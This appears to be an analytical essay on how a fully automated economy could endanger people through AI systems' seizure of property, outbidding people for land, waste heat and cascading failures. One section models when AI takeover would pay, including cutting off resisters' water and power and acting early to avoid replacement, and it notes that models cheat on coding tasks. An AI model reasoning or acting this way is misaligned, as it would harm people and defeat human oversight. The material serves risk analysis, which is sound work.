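Taking property from humans alone would be harder if people and AI systems owned shares in the same companies and the same courts protected both. An attack on human shareholders could then make the AI shareholders worry about their own claims. It would be easier if people lived on separate payments that no AI system received. Shared law therefore protects people best when AI systems cannot easily separate human claims from their own.

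### Who would enforce human claims

Economic models usually assume that property is secure. In practice, a share in a company is an entry in a database, and accountants, judges and police officers make the company honour it. If AI systems did their work and also ran the factories, human owners would depend on AI both to produce goods and to enforce their ownership.

The systems could deprive people of the benefits of ownership without openly abolishing human property. They could stop paying dividends, persuade a legislature to change what shareholders are entitled to, or dilute the shareholders' claims. Suppose people own all 100 shares in the pump company, and its software issues 300 new shares to other AI-run companies for almost nothing. The original owners still have their 100 shares, but these now represent only a quarter of the company. Shareholders can challenge such a deal in court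 today, but that would help them little if the judge relied on the same AI systems for advice.

There are also reasons to expect property to survive. AI companies already train their models to follow written rules, including obeying the law. If this training continued to work as the models became more powerful, they might protect people's property as the law requires. Governments and wealthy investors would also want to keep the existing system, and during a rapid change they would have little time to design a new one.

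But today's models sometimes cheat on programming tasks despite these rules, so more powerful ones might not obey rules that they could safely break. Companies also wrote many of the rules for assistants that answer requests, not for systems that could overthrow a government. Even perfectly obedient systems might not protect today's owners, because the people who controlled the systems could change the rules. Industrialists displaced landed aristocrats after an earlier change in technology, and a small group in charge of AI might likewise displace today's shareholders.

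A property claim is thus only as strong as its enforcement. Legal title still has value while AI systems need people, or courts that people control, because a clear title gives everyone a reason to settle disputes peacefully. Once the systems need neither, a title protects its owner only if they choose to respect it.

### When taking over would pay

AI systems could take over through production if they could maintain themselves without people and expected to gain more from seizing resources than from trading for them. The decision to seize can be written as

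p × W − C > E

where p is the chance of success, W is the value of everything the systems would control after winning, C is the cost of fighting, and E is what they expect from continuing to trade and keep their own property. The formula assumes that they get nothing if they fail. The figures below are invented.

| Situation | W | C | E | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People still run essential mines and chip plants | 60 | 10 | 100 | Seizure never pays |
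| Machines maintain themselves, and trade with people is valuable | 200 | 10 | 100 | More than 55% |
| Machines maintain themselves, and trade is worth little | 200 | 10 | 60 | More than 35% |
| The same, but AI systems also run the police and army | 200 | 2 | 60 | More than 31% |

As long as people run essential industries, AI systems would be making a mistake to start a conflict with people even if they were certain to win, because their machines would soon wear out and nobody would replace them. Self-reproducing capital removes this protection. Giving AI systems control of the police and army hardly changes how likely victory must be for a conflict to be worth starting, but it greatly increases their chance of winning. They might then win without much fighting, because they could cut off water and electricity to anyone who resisted while supplying their own factories.

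In 2026, people still do part of the work at every stage of production, so AI systems could not yet survive for long after taking over. A patient system might wait until AI systems could. But its owners might replace it first, which would give it a reason to act early, even with a poor chance of success.

Under the formula, property rights do more to keep the peace as AI systems own more, because a higher E leaves them less to gain from violence. If they legally owned enough to raise E to 180 in the second row of the table, seizing the rest would be worthwhile only with at least a 95 percent chance of success. But by then people might have little property left.

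AI systems could reach that position through ordinary investment. Growiec and colleagues point out that a country's people have the same incomes whether profits go to foreigners or to autonomous AI. Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI can therefore also roughly represent one where AI systems keep their own earnings. Like the foreign owner in the simulation, AI systems that reinvested everything could come to own most of the country's capital without theft or violence. If they spent their earnings on their own projects instead, they would gain no ownership, but the country would probably become poorer.

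A government could limit the AI systems' share with taxes, as in the simulation, provided that it acted while it could still collect them.

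## How automated industry could crowd out human life

Automated industry could leave people without the means to live even if nobody seized their property. Machines or their owners could outbid people for land, energy and materials. Industry could also damage the environment as a side effect, no matter who owns the industry. Growiec and colleagues expect that a human economy and an AI economy on the same finite planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operated entirely in space.

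### Outbidding people for scarce resources

In 1798 the English economist Thomas Malthus argued that a population grows until its food runs short. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz extend this argument to AI. To survive and multiply, people need food and housing, while AI systems need energy, silicon and aluminium. Raising a child takes about as much food as it ever did, but each generation of chips does more with the same amount of energy and material. If both populations keep growing, the AI systems can afford to pay more for whatever runs short.

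People would probably benefit at first. AI systems would raise the price of things like silicon, which few people buy directly, but make most goods cheaper. Wages might not fall, because factories could multiply along with the machines that work in them. The danger begins when production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Industry's demand then raises its price, and its owners take the gains while wages buy less and less. Workers could also become worse off simply because their homes stand on land that industry could use.

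The population might shrink as more and more couples decided that they could not afford children. Korinek and Stiglitz do not expect this to look like a famine. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation would be about a third smaller than the last, and 8 billion people would dwindle to about 140 million after ten generations, or roughly 300 years. People could reverse this slow decline at any point if they still had the resources. Birth rates are also low today in many rich countries where nobody competes with machines for food, so rising prices would be only one of several causes.

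### One hectare of wheat or solar panels

Suppose a landowner can rent one hectare to a wheat farmer or to a company that covers it with solar panels and sells the power to a data centre. The yields and prices below are round assumptions close to recent world levels, and the costs are rougher assumptions.

| | Wheat | Solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 3.5 tonnes | 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) |
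| Price | $220 per tonne | $40 per MWh |
| Revenue | $770 | $40,000 |
| Costs other than land | $470 | $37,000 |
| Left to pay for the land | $300 | $3,000 |

The solar company earns about 50 times as much as the farmer, but most of that pays for the panels, so it can offer only ten times the rent. To match the offer, the farmer would have to sell wheat for about $990 a tonne. A person who lived on bread would need about 250 kilograms of wheat a year, which would then cost $250 instead of $55. Most people in rich countries could easily pay that, but it would be a disaster for the poorest people in the world.

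A solar company could pay much higher rent if computing were valuable enough. A hectare of wheat feeds about 14 people. Solar panels on the same hectare could power 11 AI servers that each draw 10 kilowatts, and by Binder's estimate each server could do the mental work of more than a hundred workers. If a server's owner paid $400 per MWh, a year's power for it would cost about $35,000, less than the wages of a single worker on $30 an hour. At that price, the solar company could pay $363,000 a year to rent the hectare. To compete, wheat would have to sell for about $104,000 a tonne, or $26,000 for one person's yearly supply.

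Electricity would not stay at $400 per MWh while companies could still produce it for $40 in a desert, so rents would get this high only after industry had filled nearly all the suitable land. Each server would also earn less as the number of servers grew. The example therefore shows how people could be outbid for land late in an industrial explosion, not that data centres are about to cause hunger.

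### The income a person would need

Someone without wages would have to pay for necessities out of income from capital, and that income would have to grow as fast as prices did. If necessities cost N this year, their cost rises at a rate g, and capital earns a return r, the capital she needs is

K = N / (r − g)

If a year's supply of wheat costs $26,000 and savings earn 30 percent a year, a person living off her savings needs $260,000 to keep buying that much wheat indefinitely when its price rises by 20 percent a year. She needs $520,000 if the price rises by 25 percent a year, and $2.6 million if it rises by 29 percent. Once prices rise as fast as her capital grows, any amount of savings eventually runs out, and enough to buy 20 years of necessities at today's prices lasts only 20 years.

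The kind of property a person owns matters as much as the amount. If she owns the fourteenth of a hectare that grows her food, she can ignore the price of land. Shares in a company that owns land would also protect her, since they would rise in value with rents. Cash or a fixed government benefit would not. People who own nothing could not bid for land at all unless somebody gave them an income.

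### How much heat the Earth can take

The production web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* ends with companies using up farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air. Running out of oxygen is the least plausible of these outcomes. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of it, and burning fuel uses roughly 40 billion tonnes a year, so the supply would last about 30,000 years at today's rate. Burning all the coal, oil and gas would use a percent or two of it.

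Waste heat is a firmer limit, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, however clean its source. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts.

Sunlight delivers far more. It reaches the top of the atmosphere at 1,360 watts per square metre, but averages a quarter of that over the whole surface because the Earth is a sphere and half of it is always dark. The planet reflects about 30 percent and absorbs the other 238 watts per square metre, or about 121,000 TW over its 510 million square kilometres. One percent of that is 1,210 TW, which is 64 times current energy use, or six doublings.

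Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much such heat would warm a planet. A warmer surface radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so the Earth heats up until it radiates away the extra energy. If x is waste heat as a fraction of the sunlight absorbed, and the Earth's average temperature is 288 kelvin (15°C), the warming is

288 × [(1 + x)^(1/4) − 1]

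The table applies this formula to the temperatures that Balbi and Lingam discuss, starting from today's energy use. The last column assumes that energy use keeps growing at 1.7 percent a year, as it did in 2025.

| Warming | Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Possible effect | Doublings from today | Years at 1.7% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7°C | 1% | Heating close to that from today's excess greenhouse gases | 6.0 | 250 |
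| 6°C | 8.6% | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 9.1 | 370 |
| 12°C | 18% | Large areas too hot for people and many other mammals | 10.1 | 420 |
| 42°C | 72% | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 12.2 | 500 |

If an automated economy doubled its energy use every year, the values in the last column would be 6, 9, 10 and 12 years. Balbi and Lingam assume much slower growth, about 1 percent a year, and find that a planet like the Earth would still become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth. Greater efficiency would not help for long, because cutting waste heat to a tenth would allow only 3.3 more doublings.

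The model treats the Earth as a single surface with one temperature and probably underestimates warming. Greenhouse gases from human activity already add 2.7 watts per square metre. The formula predicts 0.8°C of warming from that, but the world has warmed by well over 1°C. When Balbi and Lingam compared their model with a climate simulation of waste heat in industrial regions, their model gave 0.36°C and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. An error of this size would bring the limits closer by less than one doubling.

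For now, waste heat hardly matters to the climate. It adds 0.04 watts per square metre, about a seventieth of what greenhouse gases add, so emissions from burning coal and gas are the more immediate danger.

### Why the source of energy matters

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, so all of it adds heat to the Earth. Power beamed down from satellites also adds heat, because the sunlight they collect would have missed the Earth. A solar panel on the ground mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It adds heat only because it is darker than the surface it covers and absorbs some light that the surface would have reflected into space.

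Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel, which reflects nothing and turns all sunlight into electricity, would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. They call this a lower bound. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the light, so they have to darken a larger area for the same amount of power. A better estimate of the heat added per unit of electricity is

(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) / efficiency of the panel

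In the table, the panels are 20 percent efficient and reflect 10 percent of the light. The power stations turn a third of their heat into electricity, and the ground station for the satellites captures 85 percent of the beam.

| Source | Extra heat per unit of electricity |
|---|---|
| Panels on farmland that reflects 20% of light | 0.5 |
| Panels on pale desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 |
| Power beamed from space | 1.2 |
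| Fission, or fusion that drives a steam turbine | 3 |

Solar power on the ground adds much less heat than nuclear power does. It also adds less than beamed power if the panels stand on dark ground. In a pale desert, today's panels would have no advantage over beamed power, but more efficient ones would.

Solar power would run into a shortage of land first. At 1,000 MWh per hectare each year, panels that supplied all 19 TW the world now uses would cover about 170 million hectares, a tenth of today's cropland. After a little over three more doublings, they would cover an area equal to all of it. Companies would presumably start with deserts, and the Sahara alone could supply about five times the world's present energy use. But an economy that doubled every year would fill the Sahara in two or three years, and companies would then bid for farmland. An automated economy that chose nuclear power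 to save land would reach the heat limit sooner.

### What data centres and chip plants use today

Data centres now use about 500 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects this to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to IEA figures in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), so data centres account for a little under 2 percent of the total.

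Data centres' use of 500 TWh a year averages 0.057 TW, about one part in two million of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. For data centres alone to reach 1 percent, their electricity use would have to double more than 14 times. It rose by 17 percent in 2025, and at that rate reaching 1 percent would take a little over 60 years. Growth is very unlikely to continue at that pace for so long without self-reproducing capital.

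Data centres' emissions are a more immediate problem. The IEA expects them to rise by 70 percent by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. By then, natural gas should supply about 60 percent of the electricity for American data centres, and coal about half of the electricity for China's AI data centres. By August 2026, companies had planned about 180 gigawatts of new gas power stations linked to American data centres, nearly equal to the European Union's entire gas power capacity.

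Water and land use are harder to measure, so these estimates rest on rough assumptions. If data centres evaporated two litres of water for each kilowatt-hour, they would use about 1 cubic kilometre a year. A hundred large chip plants that each used 40,000 cubic metres a day would add about 1.5 cubic kilometres. People take about 4,000 cubic kilometres a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers. Solar farms that produced all the electricity for data centres would cover about 500,000 hectares, an area equal to 0.03 percent of the world's cropland, and the buildings would add perhaps a tenth to that.

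Local shortages don't show up in these averages. A single chip plant can strain the water supply of a dry region. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can carry, and the IEA does not expect companies to build all of them. Where a data centre is connected, its neighbours may pay more for electricity. This is the market route on a very small scale, but the neighbours can still object, vote and move.

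### Who would allow it?

Governments already have simple ways to stop industry from taking over land and power supplies. A data centre needs a building permit and usually a grid connection. Infobae reported that more than 2,500 gigawatts of power stations, storage and large users were waiting for grid connections worldwide. A company that builds its own gas power station can avoid that wait, but it still needs a site and a supply of fuel.

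The heat limit would be harder to enforce because every country shares the heat. A country with a tenth of the world's industry would keep all the profit from doubling its factories but suffer only part of the warming. Carbon dioxide emissions create the same problem, and governments have handled it badly. The Energy Institute reports that energy emissions rose another 1.1 percent in 2025, after decades of warnings, and that fossil fuels still supply 86 percent of the world's energy. Countries do respond to a shared danger, but slowly. In 2025, renewables were the largest source of new energy supply for the first time outside a recession.

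At today's growth rates, governments could respond slowly and still act in time, because warming from waste heat would take more than a century to rise from 0.7°C to 6°C. If industry doubled every year, they would have about three years. Machines might also have little reason to stop in time, since many of them could keep working in heat that would kill people.

Balbi and Lingam describe three possible outcomes for a civilisation in this position: it dies out, stops increasing its energy use, or moves industry into space. They add that a collapse could end the growth without killing everyone. People could gain some time by reflecting sunlight with particles in the air or shades in orbit, though this would leave less light for solar panels and crops.

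Moving industry into space would remove the limit, because factories there could radiate their heat away without warming the Earth. But companies might not move in time. The first factories, launch sites and power stations would be on Earth, and owners would have little reason to leave while land and energy here were cheaper than a launch. A tax on waste heat could give them a reason to move. If power generated in space were beamed back to Earth, much of the heat would come with it.

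Extinction by either route therefore seems unlikely while people still control their governments, since voters would have to do nothing for years as food prices or temperatures rose. It becomes much more plausible if people have already lost control in some other way, or if growth is so fast that a delay of a few years would be too long.

### What it would cost to leave room for people

A fast-growing economy would lose very little by leaving people what they need. If an economy that doubled every year had to leave half of the Earth's land alone, it would run out of land one year earlier. After that, it would stay half as large on Earth as it could have been, but it could continue to grow in space. So little of the Sun's light reaches the Earth that an industry in space could leave all of it alone and lose almost nothing.

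Water would be cheap too. Desalinating the 50 cubic metres a person might use at home in a year takes about 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $8 at the solar company's original price.

Those who could preserve other life at little sacrifice will not necessarily do so. People have driven many species to extinction by clearing land they could have done without, though they have also set aside roughly a sixth of the world's land as protected areas, which benefits animals that could never have bought it.

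Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a legal protection. People own much of the world's land and other scarce resources today, and they could keep using them however high prices rose, as long as they never sold. But they would be tempted to sell, because AI systems might be more patient than people and earn more from the same land. Governments might have to forbid sales to AI systems. Energy is used up, so people would need a permanent right to a certain amount each year, or an income that rose with its price.

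A ban on land sales would not be enough to keep people in their homes if taxes followed market prices. At an annual rent of $363,000 a hectare and a return of 5 percent, a plot of 500 square metres would be worth $363,000. A 2 percent land tax would then cost the household more than $7,000 a year, and a family with no income would lose its home without agreeing to sell. If people still made the laws, they could exempt a basic plot for each person from the tax.

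## How automated production could break down and take society with it

An automated economy could also endanger people by breaking down. If machines supplied all the food, water and power and then failed everywhere at once, a society that had forgotten how to manage without them might never recover. An ordinary fault could cause this if it spread far enough, even without AI deliberately taking over production.

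### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents sooner or later, however carefully people run them. One of his main examples was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

Perrow called a system complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. He called it tightly coupled if it has so little slack that a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because people know what happens when it breaks. A university is complex, but its departments are loosely coupled, so a problem in one can usually wait a few days. Perrow expected faults to combine and spread into accidents in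 systems that are both complex and tightly coupled.

An automated supply chain could easily be both. Suppose the pump company keeps only six hours' worth of bearings, because storage costs money. A faulty sensor at the bearing maker flags a good batch as defective, so the maker's software scraps it and postpones deliveries. Software at forty customers treats the delay as a shortage and orders double from every other supplier. Those suppliers' software books extra lorries, and a dairy can no longer find any for its milk. The faulty sensor has disrupted the milk supply through a connection nobody designed. If the customers had kept two weeks' stock, they could have waited while somebody checked the sensor.

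Automation can both ease and worsen this problem. Software can trace a fault in seconds, but fast, reliable reordering also makes spare stock look wasteful, so companies have a reason to get rid of it.

Long chains are fragile even without surprises. David Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, gives the arithmetic for a system in which every part is essential and parts fail independently. If part i fails with probability Fᵢ, the whole system fails with probability

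1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

With ten parts that each fail with probability 1 percent, this comes to 9.6 percent. With a hundred parts it is 63 percent.

### When every supplier runs the same software

The usual remedy is to have spare suppliers. If any one of ten suppliers could fill the pump company's order, and each fails independently with a probability of 1 percent a year, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is

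0.01^10 = 10^−20

which is practically zero. Now suppose that all ten use the same AI model to run their plants, and that the model has a fault that stops every plant with a probability of 1 percent a year. The chance that all ten fail together is then close to 1 percent.

When several suppliers fail at once because they share a faulty model, engineers call this a common-cause failure. The risk is hard to notice in advance because each supplier's own record looks the same whether or not the suppliers share the fault. If ten suppliers each fail once every hundred years on average, independent failures would occur about once every ten years, while a shared fault would make all ten fail together about once every hundred years.

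Even if only one in a thousand of a supplier's failures came from the shared model, the chance of losing all ten suppliers would be about 10^−5, a thousand trillion times higher than if they failed independently. Adding an eleventh supplier with the same model would barely reduce that risk, while adding one with different software would reduce it about a hundredfold.

Companies often do not know when their suppliers depend on the same source. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, in which 12 to 13 percent of firms' direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain.

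AI could make such accidents rarer but larger. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) points out that AI systems might make fewer errors than the people they replace and still do more harm, if they run connected infrastructure in which one fault can stop everything.

### Failures so far

Automated systems have already failed on a large scale several times.

| Failure | Scale | Recovery |
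|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | The Dow Jones share index was down about 9 percent at its lowest point | Most of the sudden fall reversed within about half an hour |
| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed | Nearly all were working again within ten days |
| Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025 | Mainland Spain and Portugal, more than 50 million people | About 16 hours |
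| Amazon cloud outage, 19–20 October 2025 | Banks, shops, games and messaging services in many countries | About 15 hours |

The flash crash is a clear case of tight coupling. According to the American regulators who investigated it, a fund's program was selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a speed that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth with each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The futures stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

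The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure. One faulty update to the company's security software crashed computers at airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

At Amazon, two automatic programs that maintained internet address records interfered with each other and left the address of a widely used database blank. Engineers had to correct the record because the programs could not. In Spain, rising voltage made power plants disconnect for protection, which raised the voltage further and made more plants disconnect.

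None of these failures came near a global catastrophe, mainly because people fixed them before essential supplies ran out. Shops and homes hold enough food for days, and hospitals have generators. Most systems also kept working. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected less than 1 percent of Windows machines. Little equipment was damaged. Plenty of people also knew how to repair what had failed, though a fully automated economy might not have such people.

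### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim argues that failures of this kind could eventually destroy civilisation. He builds on Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim adds that technologies represented by the harmless balls could together destroy civilisation even if no black ball is drawn. His fragile world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

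Companies spend too little on preventing failures, partly because a company can lose no more than everything it has, even if its failure ruins other people too. Suppose an outage has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost a power company $1 billion and everyone else $50 billion. Preventing it is worth $10 million a year to the company but $510 million a year to society as a whole.

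Moderate protection could even increase the danger, because it prevents the small failures that would have warned people while engineers build new systems on top of a weak one. When the weak system finally fails, going back to something safer might mean undoing four or five generations of technology.

A complete collapse would also require that failures spread between systems or share a cause, and that people have no simpler systems to fall back on.

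Manheim lists several developments that would refute the hypothesis. New technology might make all critical systems sturdier, society might become rich enough to afford plenty of spare capacity, or people might learn to find weak points before they cause trouble. An automated economy could help with all of these. If it doubled every year, it could fill its warehouses cheaply, and AI could search for hidden faults. But fierce competition might use up the new wealth, as it does in the production web.

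We can infer little about the danger this century from the claim that collapse is almost certain in the long run. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a thousand years and more than 99 percent over five thousand, even if fragility never increases. Manheim gives good reasons to think the yearly risk could rise, but he does not measure it.

### What would happen without electricity

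Researchers have studied the loss of electricity in the most detail, because almost every machine depends on it. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers several possible causes: an extreme solar storm, a coordinated cyberattack, a very deadly pandemic, or nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse (EMP) damages electronics.

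In one pandemic example, so many workers are sick or afraid that utilities cannot repair ordinary storm damage. Power stations shut down automatically when supply and demand no longer match, and there are too few staff to restart them. Phones, water pumps and oil wells then stop. Without fuel and communications, nobody can deliver the parts needed to repair the grid.

If equipment were destroyed, repairs could take much longer than they did in Spain. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) puts the wait for an American-made high-voltage transformer at 12 to 24 months, even when demand is low. According to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), the world's food reserves would last only 4 to 7 months.

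Experts disagree about how many transformers would be lost in a severe solar storm. In 1989 a solar storm shut down Quebec's grid within 93 seconds and left 6 million people without power for nine hours, but the rapid shutdown probably saved the transformers from overheating. One simulation found that a stronger storm, like the one in 1921, could damage more than 300 American transformers and cut off power to 130 million people, but the electricity industry's reliability body expects only temporary instability.

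The likelihood of such a storm is just as uncertain. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.033 percent a year for a storm as strong as the one in 1859, the largest on record. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* cites 12 percent a decade, or about 1.3 percent a year, which is nearly forty times as high.

The Northeast blackout of 2003 left 50 million people without power for a day and contributed to at least 11 deaths. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2017) presents it as a warning about electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks because the original damage affected far less than 1 percent of the system. The blackout is good evidence that failures can spread, but the quick recovery suggests that a blackout is much less dangerous when the equipment survives.

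### How much food would be left

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how a worldwide loss of electricity would affect yields of corn, rice, soybeans and wheat, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. They compared yields around the world with farmers' use of fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, adjusting for climate and soil, and then calculated what yields would be without those inputs.

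In the first year, farmers would still have fuel for their tractors and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser. After that, they would have to rely on animals, manure and irrigation without powered pumps.

| Crop | Fall in yield in the first year | Fall once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Yields would fall most on the most industrialised farmland, by up to 75 percent in places such as Central Europe. They would fall less in Africa, by about 26 percent on average, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

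One weakness of the model is that it predicts rice would grow better without pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues attribute partly to poor data. They also had to leave out seed supply and farmers' knowledge of older methods, and they expect most of the missing factors to worsen the losses. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a fall of 60 percent.

Even such low yields might keep everyone alive. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate these yields at about 1.3 tonnes per hectare. On roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland, that would produce about 2.1 billion tonnes a year, or 250 kilograms for each of the world's 8.2 billion people. This is about what a person living on bread needs, but it leaves almost nothing for seed, waste or animals. People would also have to stop feeding grain to livestock and carry the food to cities without lorries.

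### Estimates of deaths

The most alarming estimates of deaths from a long American blackout have little evidence to support them. Power Magazine reported that James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee that either two thirds or 90 percent of the population would die within a year or so, depending on the estimate. The review of threats to the American grid found no published model behind the 90 percent figure and could not trace it to a primary source. A federal commission on EMP attacks later reported only that millions would probably die, according to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*.

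In *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024) modelled how the electric grid, fuel, the internet, transport and workers depend on one another, and checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts. They found that the United States might avoid famine after a cyberattack on its grid if people shared food fairly. Famine could follow if an electromagnetic pulse cut power to most of the country and recovery took a year.

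Blouin and colleagues call this a first attempt to quantify how food supplies worsen as an outage continues. It covers one country, which could receive help from abroad, so it cannot provide a death toll for a worldwide failure. That toll would depend heavily on whether governments kept working and countries with surplus food kept exporting it.

### When nobody can restart the machines

An outage could become permanent if people lost the means to repair the machines before they could get them running again. Automation would make this more likely by removing the skills and spare equipment that people fall back on today.

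Skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before the AI was introduced, but in only 22 percent when they worked without it afterward. The study did not assign doctors to AI at random, so something else may have caused part of the decline.

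Whole trades would disappear more slowly. If careers last forty years and nobody new learns a trade, about half the people who know it will retire within twenty years, and the rest within forty. Kulveit and colleagues argued that people avoid jobs they expect AI to take, so training could stop long before machines could do the work.

Old equipment disappears as well. Manheim gives the example of a dairy farm that has replaced its paper records with a remote server. If the server fails, the farmer may not know how much feed is left or what to order. A company also can't easily go back to old software, because it may not run on new computers and the factories that made the old computers closed long ago.

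Restarting can also require the thing that has failed. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so grid operators keep a few that can start without it and use them to start the rest. An automated economy could contain many more of these circular dependencies. Chip plants might need robots, robots need chips, and both might need instructions from a data centre that has no power. A country could prepare for the dependencies it knew about, but a complex system would probably contain some that nobody had noticed.

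This gives self-reproducing capital a weakness that a human workforce does not have. People can work with hand tools and no electricity, though slowly and badly. A stock of machines that can rebuild itself only while most of it is running might be unable to restart after a complete shutdown.

### Reasons to expect recovery

If enough machines survived, however, they could repair the damage quickly. An economy that doubled every year could recover from losing half its machines in one year, and from losing 90 percent in a little over three. Robots could also keep working through a pandemic that kept human repair crews at home. These advantages would be greatest after physical damage, such as damage from an earthquake or a solar storm, and much smaller if a fault in shared software had stopped the repair robots too.

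AI could make shared faults less common by making it cheap to write several different programs for the same task. Engineers can already protect a system this way by having separate teams write the programs, but they rarely do so because it is expensive. However, versions written by one AI model might contain the same mistakes. Manheim contrasts engineered backups, which are usually near copies of the original, with ecosystems, where several different species can do the same job.

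Local production would help too. A town with its own solar panels, workshop and greenhouses could survive the failure of a distant port. But if all its machines needed chips from the same few plants, the town would still depend on the outside world when those chips needed replacing. Simpler equipment would be a better backup. The research group ALLFED describes a 2025 study of how people could use modified cars to generate electricity from wood gas after a loss of infrastructure.

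Several studies find that people could survive without industry. *Feeding everyone if industry is disabled* (Cole et al., 2016) concludes that non-industrial methods could feed everyone on Earth several times over. *Non-food needs if industry is disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger et al., 2016) concludes that such methods could also meet nearly everyone's need for water, shelter and other essentials in the short and medium term.

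Such plans would work only if people heard about them in time. Denkenberger and colleagues propose a network of 10 large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 small receivers with their own power, so that 80 percent of the world's population would be within a day's journey of instructions. They estimate that the radios, tests and planning would cost about $30 million, compared with roughly $20 billion to protect the American grid against solar storms and EMP attacks.

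David Denkenberger co-wrote at least four of the studies described here, some alarming and some reassuring, so they are not independent checks on one another. The remedies they propose are also largely untested.

History gives some support to the optimists. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, but cities, trade and governments survived. West Germany and Japan regained their pre-war output within about ten years of 1945, despite ruined cities. But both countries still had millions of people who knew how to run a factory, and both received help from abroad. After a worldwide failure of automated production, societies could lack both that knowledge and outside help.

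### Collapse and extinction

Rome shows how long a recovery can take. The city shrank from about a million people to a few tens of thousands after the western empire fell, and did not reach a million again until the twentieth century. But throughout that time, people in Italy kept farming, trading and raising children.

A collapse can therefore be terrible without threatening humanity's survival. If the unsupported 90 percent figure held for the whole world, about 820 million people would remain, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-1700s. Denkenberger and colleagues think a loss of industry is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

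A collapse that left survivors could still be an existential catastrophe if civilisation never recovered. Earlier generations might have used up the easily accessible coal, oil and ores needed to rebuild, though survivors could dig metal out of landfills. The climate might be less stable than it has been for the past 10,000 years, or people might have lost too much technical knowledge. If recovery took long enough, an asteroid or a giant volcanic eruption could wipe out a population that no longer had the means to protect itself.

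Denkenberger and colleagues tried to quantify this danger. People at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, judged on average that a global loss of industry would destroy 16 percent of humanity's long-term potential. Anders Sandberg's estimate averaged 7 percent. Denkenberger and colleagues multiplied these figures by average yearly probabilities of such a loss of 0.3 and 0.09 percent, respectively. The expected loss of humanity's potential is about 0.05 percent a year using the conference figure and 0.006 percent using Sandberg's. All four inputs are largely guesswork, and they describe today's economy, in which people still do most of the farming, electrical work and engineering.

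## Proposals for owning and controlling automated production

Most proposals for sharing the gains from automation would give people an income, which would keep them fed but would not let them stop a company or government that was harming them. Trammell and Ho therefore sort the main proposals by how much control each would give citizens over the capital that supports them.

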